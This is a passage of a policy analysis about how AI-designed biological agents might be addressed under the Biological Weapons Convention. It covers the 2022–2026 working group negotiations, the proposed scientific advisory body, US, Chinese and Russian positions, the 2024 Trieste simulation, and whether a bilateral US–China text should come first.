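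Members rely on Review Conference language for decades after it is agreed. A draft decision from October 2025, for instance, cites six Review Conferences, going back to the second in 1986, for the view that members should not use Article III to restrict peaceful trade. CBW Events reports that in August 2026, negotiators settled one paragraph on trade restrictions only after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had agreed.

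The same week, delegates paused over a 2011 text that used the word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. They compared the versions in the six official languages and found that only the English one was ambiguous. American and Chinese drafters would need to take the same care with a word such as "research".

A sentence on AI would add little legally, because the 2016 conference already read Article I so broadly. Its main effect would be that a government could no longer claim that members had never considered software. The sentence would be more useful if it also covered hostile designs that exist only on a computer.

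Review Conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, meaning that no government formally objects, so one government can remove a sentence that all the others support. A government can also hold up popular text it doesn't dislike to win a concession on something else. In 2022, negotiators dropped the endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines while looking for consensus.

A failed attempt could also do some damage. If members debated whether Article I covers AI-designed agents and then published nothing, a government accused of a violation could cite the silence as evidence that members disagreed. The 2016 reading would be a good answer to that argument, but the two sponsors should still find out privately who would object before they propose anything.

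### The working group and its deadline

The main negotiation in Geneva since 2022 has taken place in the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which is open to all members. The Ninth Review Conference created the group that year and assigned it seven subjects, including scientific developments, confidence-building, and compliance and verification. It also asked the group to recommend two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for peaceful cooperation under Article X. The group works by consensus, and its mandate allows it to consider "possible legally-binding measures".

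The conference gave the group fifteen working days a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. When the group's December 2025 session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, blames procedural deadlocks for the group's failure to adopt a final report that year.

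The annual meeting that followed went worse. Members adopted an agenda but could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure. The meeting was scheduled for three days, but they closed it on the first, after setting the dates for 2026. The objectors are not named in the official draft report.

Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the working group, then tried to speed up its work. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he limited delegations to three minutes for a first comment on any paragraph and two for a second. In August, according to an automatic UN transcript, he told them he wanted no more of "my capital wants, my delegation wants".

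By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in private consultations. But the remaining 6.5% includes some of the oldest disputes, such as economic sanctions and whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no member has to stand by the parts it accepted.

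The group had used 55 of its 60 days by then. UNODA lists the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and has to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, Review Conferences would last three weeks, preceded by one week of preparatory meetings.

Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately begun to wonder about other forums, and CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious one. The protocol would be poorly suited to a promise on AI, because it does not ban developing biological weapons.

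### What the drafts contain on AI

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's text of 1 October, refers to "emerging and converging technologies" in its recommendations on science and technology but does not mention AI there. Members would watch such technologies for risks, share what they learn and take national measures against misuse. The general wording will not go out of date, but it does not commit members to examine AI in particular.

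The proposed scientific body offers a better opening. Under the October 2025 draft, it would have three parts:

- a Review Group open to experts from every member, meeting four days a year
- a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, meeting six days a year
- temporary working groups on narrow technical questions.

Governments would nominate the committee's experts, who would serve as individuals, not national representatives. The committee would advise but have no power over policy. A Review Conference or a special conference would choose its broad themes by consensus, and the annual meetings could then assign specific topics within them. A single government could therefore keep AI off the list of themes even after the committee was set up.

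In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson proposes avoiding part of this problem by having members name AI and the life sciences as the first broad theme in the same decision that creates the body. Otherwise, she argues, they could spend another year deciding what it should look at, while developers update their models within weeks. Her proposal would replace two negotiations with one, but it would also give an opponent of either the body or the theme a reason to block both.

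In August 2026, delegates agreed that the scientific body's Review Group would report to members every year, with a five-year compilation for each Review Conference. They also settled how to fill vacancies on the committee. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) cautions that new bodies will matter only if members give them money, expertise and political support. The October draft would increase the treaty's support unit from four people to seven.

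Changes to the yearly reports would probably take longer. The October draft would start a review of the reporting forms at the 2027 conference and repeat it every five years. That review could consider questions about AI, but it could also consider Russia's proposal that governments report on their military laboratories abroad. The United States would see that proposal as a continuation of Russia's accusations about Ukraine, and Russia could refuse to accept the AI questions without it.

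When he opened the August session, Meyer himself mentioned recent reports of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse. He also worried that if the 2027 conference only started new processes, members might have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032 to put the results into effect.

### American, Chinese and Russian positions

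The three governments disagree most clearly about a binding protocol. The United States rejected one in 2001 and in August 2026 was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the draft. No known American paper explains Trump's 2025 idea of AI verification. The December 2025 list includes one untitled American document, but many of the 44 papers were probably speeches that delegates could not deliver because the meeting ended early.

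China and Russia want members to resume negotiations on a binding protocol with verification, and their foreign ministers said so jointly in October 2021. The working group's compromise would create another working group to study verification and report in time for the 2032 conference. Under the October draft, the new group would consider site visits, mandatory declarations and the effect of new technology on verification. By the end of August 2026, negotiators had agreed on almost all of the subjects on the new group's list.

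The differences over scientific advice are narrower. In August, the American delegation was the only one that would not accept wording on the geographical balance of experts. It objected to how governments choose the experts but did not oppose having an advisory body. Russia made its own proposal for a scientific advisory committee before the 2016 conference, so it is not against the idea in principle. In recent sessions, however, it and Iran were the only two members to object to the direction of the draft.

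China did not stand out as an obstacle in the August plenary meetings, where CBW Events records it speaking only about the Tianjin Guidelines. But most of the bargaining took place in private, so the public record is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators wanted.

China has a longer-standing interest in linking security measures to peaceful cooperation. At the 2016 conference, it proposed a regime within the BWC that would have combined export controls with cooperation. Exporting countries currently coordinate such controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that includes the United States but not China. In 2021, China sponsored a UN resolution urging governments not to keep export restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and the United States voted against it.

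Many developing countries share this interest, and it affects the working group's whole package. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on scientific advice and peaceful cooperation would mirror each other. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused export licence, while exporters want to keep the final decision. Members have argued about this for decades, and NTI reports that it was still deeply contested at the end of the August session.

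AI would make this argument harder to settle. If the United States asked members to recognize the dangers of AI in biology, China could reply that Article X also entitles them to the benefits of AI, including biological models and perhaps the chips that the United States restricts. A sentence only about weapons would avoid the trade dispute, but because members negotiate by consensus, others could still insist on adding a second sentence about access.

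### The Trieste trial of February 2024

InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes how scientists met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024 to simulate a meeting of the proposed scientific body, with AI as the subject. The partnership organized the event with the US National Academies and invited 38 participants from 32 countries, along with 20 online observers. In November 2023, it held an invitation-only online discussion to narrow the questions for the smaller Trieste group, as the proposed Review Group would do for its committee.

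The participants heard three briefings and then split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation. They singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the BWC, because the tools that design drugs could also design toxins, and suggested that a temporary working group study it. They also proposed a primer on AI for diplomats and regular reviews of the subject. Their report notes that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

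They listed as a limitation that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses. But within about two years, the researchers whose work prompted Lewis's essay had used AI to design whole viruses that infect bacteria. This possible mistake supports the case for a standing body, since the conclusions of a single expert meeting can be out of date before the next Review Conference.

The trial showed that scientists from every UN region, including a rapporteur from Iran's Pasteur Institute, could discuss AI and biological weapons and informally endorse a common report. It was easier than a real committee's work would be, because the organizers chose the participants, remarks could not be attributed, and no one tried to write recommendations. A real committee would have to write them, and the governments that nominated its members might press them over every line. Some participants worried that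 strict controls on AI tools could hold back cooperation and keep useful tools from countries that need them. That dispute would probably cause a real committee the most trouble.

### Geneva together or a bilateral text first

The best argument for raising AI directly at the BWC is that the treaty already binds both countries and most of the other governments that matter. China says it wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, and a discussion among treaty members is closer to that than a private deal with Washington. Trump objects to international regulation of AI, but he has himself linked AI with the BWC. Neither government would have to comment on the other's laboratories, because the sentence would state what the treaty means without addressing who has complied with it.

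However, the working group may fail in December, and a major new proposal could give delegations another reason to disagree. Members could also trade the sentence away for concessions on sanctions, or weaken it until everyone can accept it. A government that wanted to embarrass the United States could use the debate to reopen the complaint about Ukraine that the Security Council rejected in 2022. If the 2027 conference ended without a result, the next one would be five years later.

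A bilateral text needs only two governments to agree and can contain a promise about conduct, which an interpretation of Article I cannot. But the United States and China took more than a year to agree on their sentence on nuclear weapons, and a similar pace would leave little time before the Review Conference. Other members might also resent a text that the two largest AI powers had written without them. The Clinton–Jiang statement of 1998 supported a protocol that collapsed three years later, so a bilateral appeal does not guarantee success in Geneva.

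It seems safer to agree on the bilateral text first and then file it in Geneva as a joint working paper, with the proposed sentence on Article I attached. If another member blocked the sentence, the two governments' promises would still stand. If the bilateral talks were too slow, Washington and Beijing could still sponsor the sentence on its own in 2027, because it only makes explicit what the treaty already covers.
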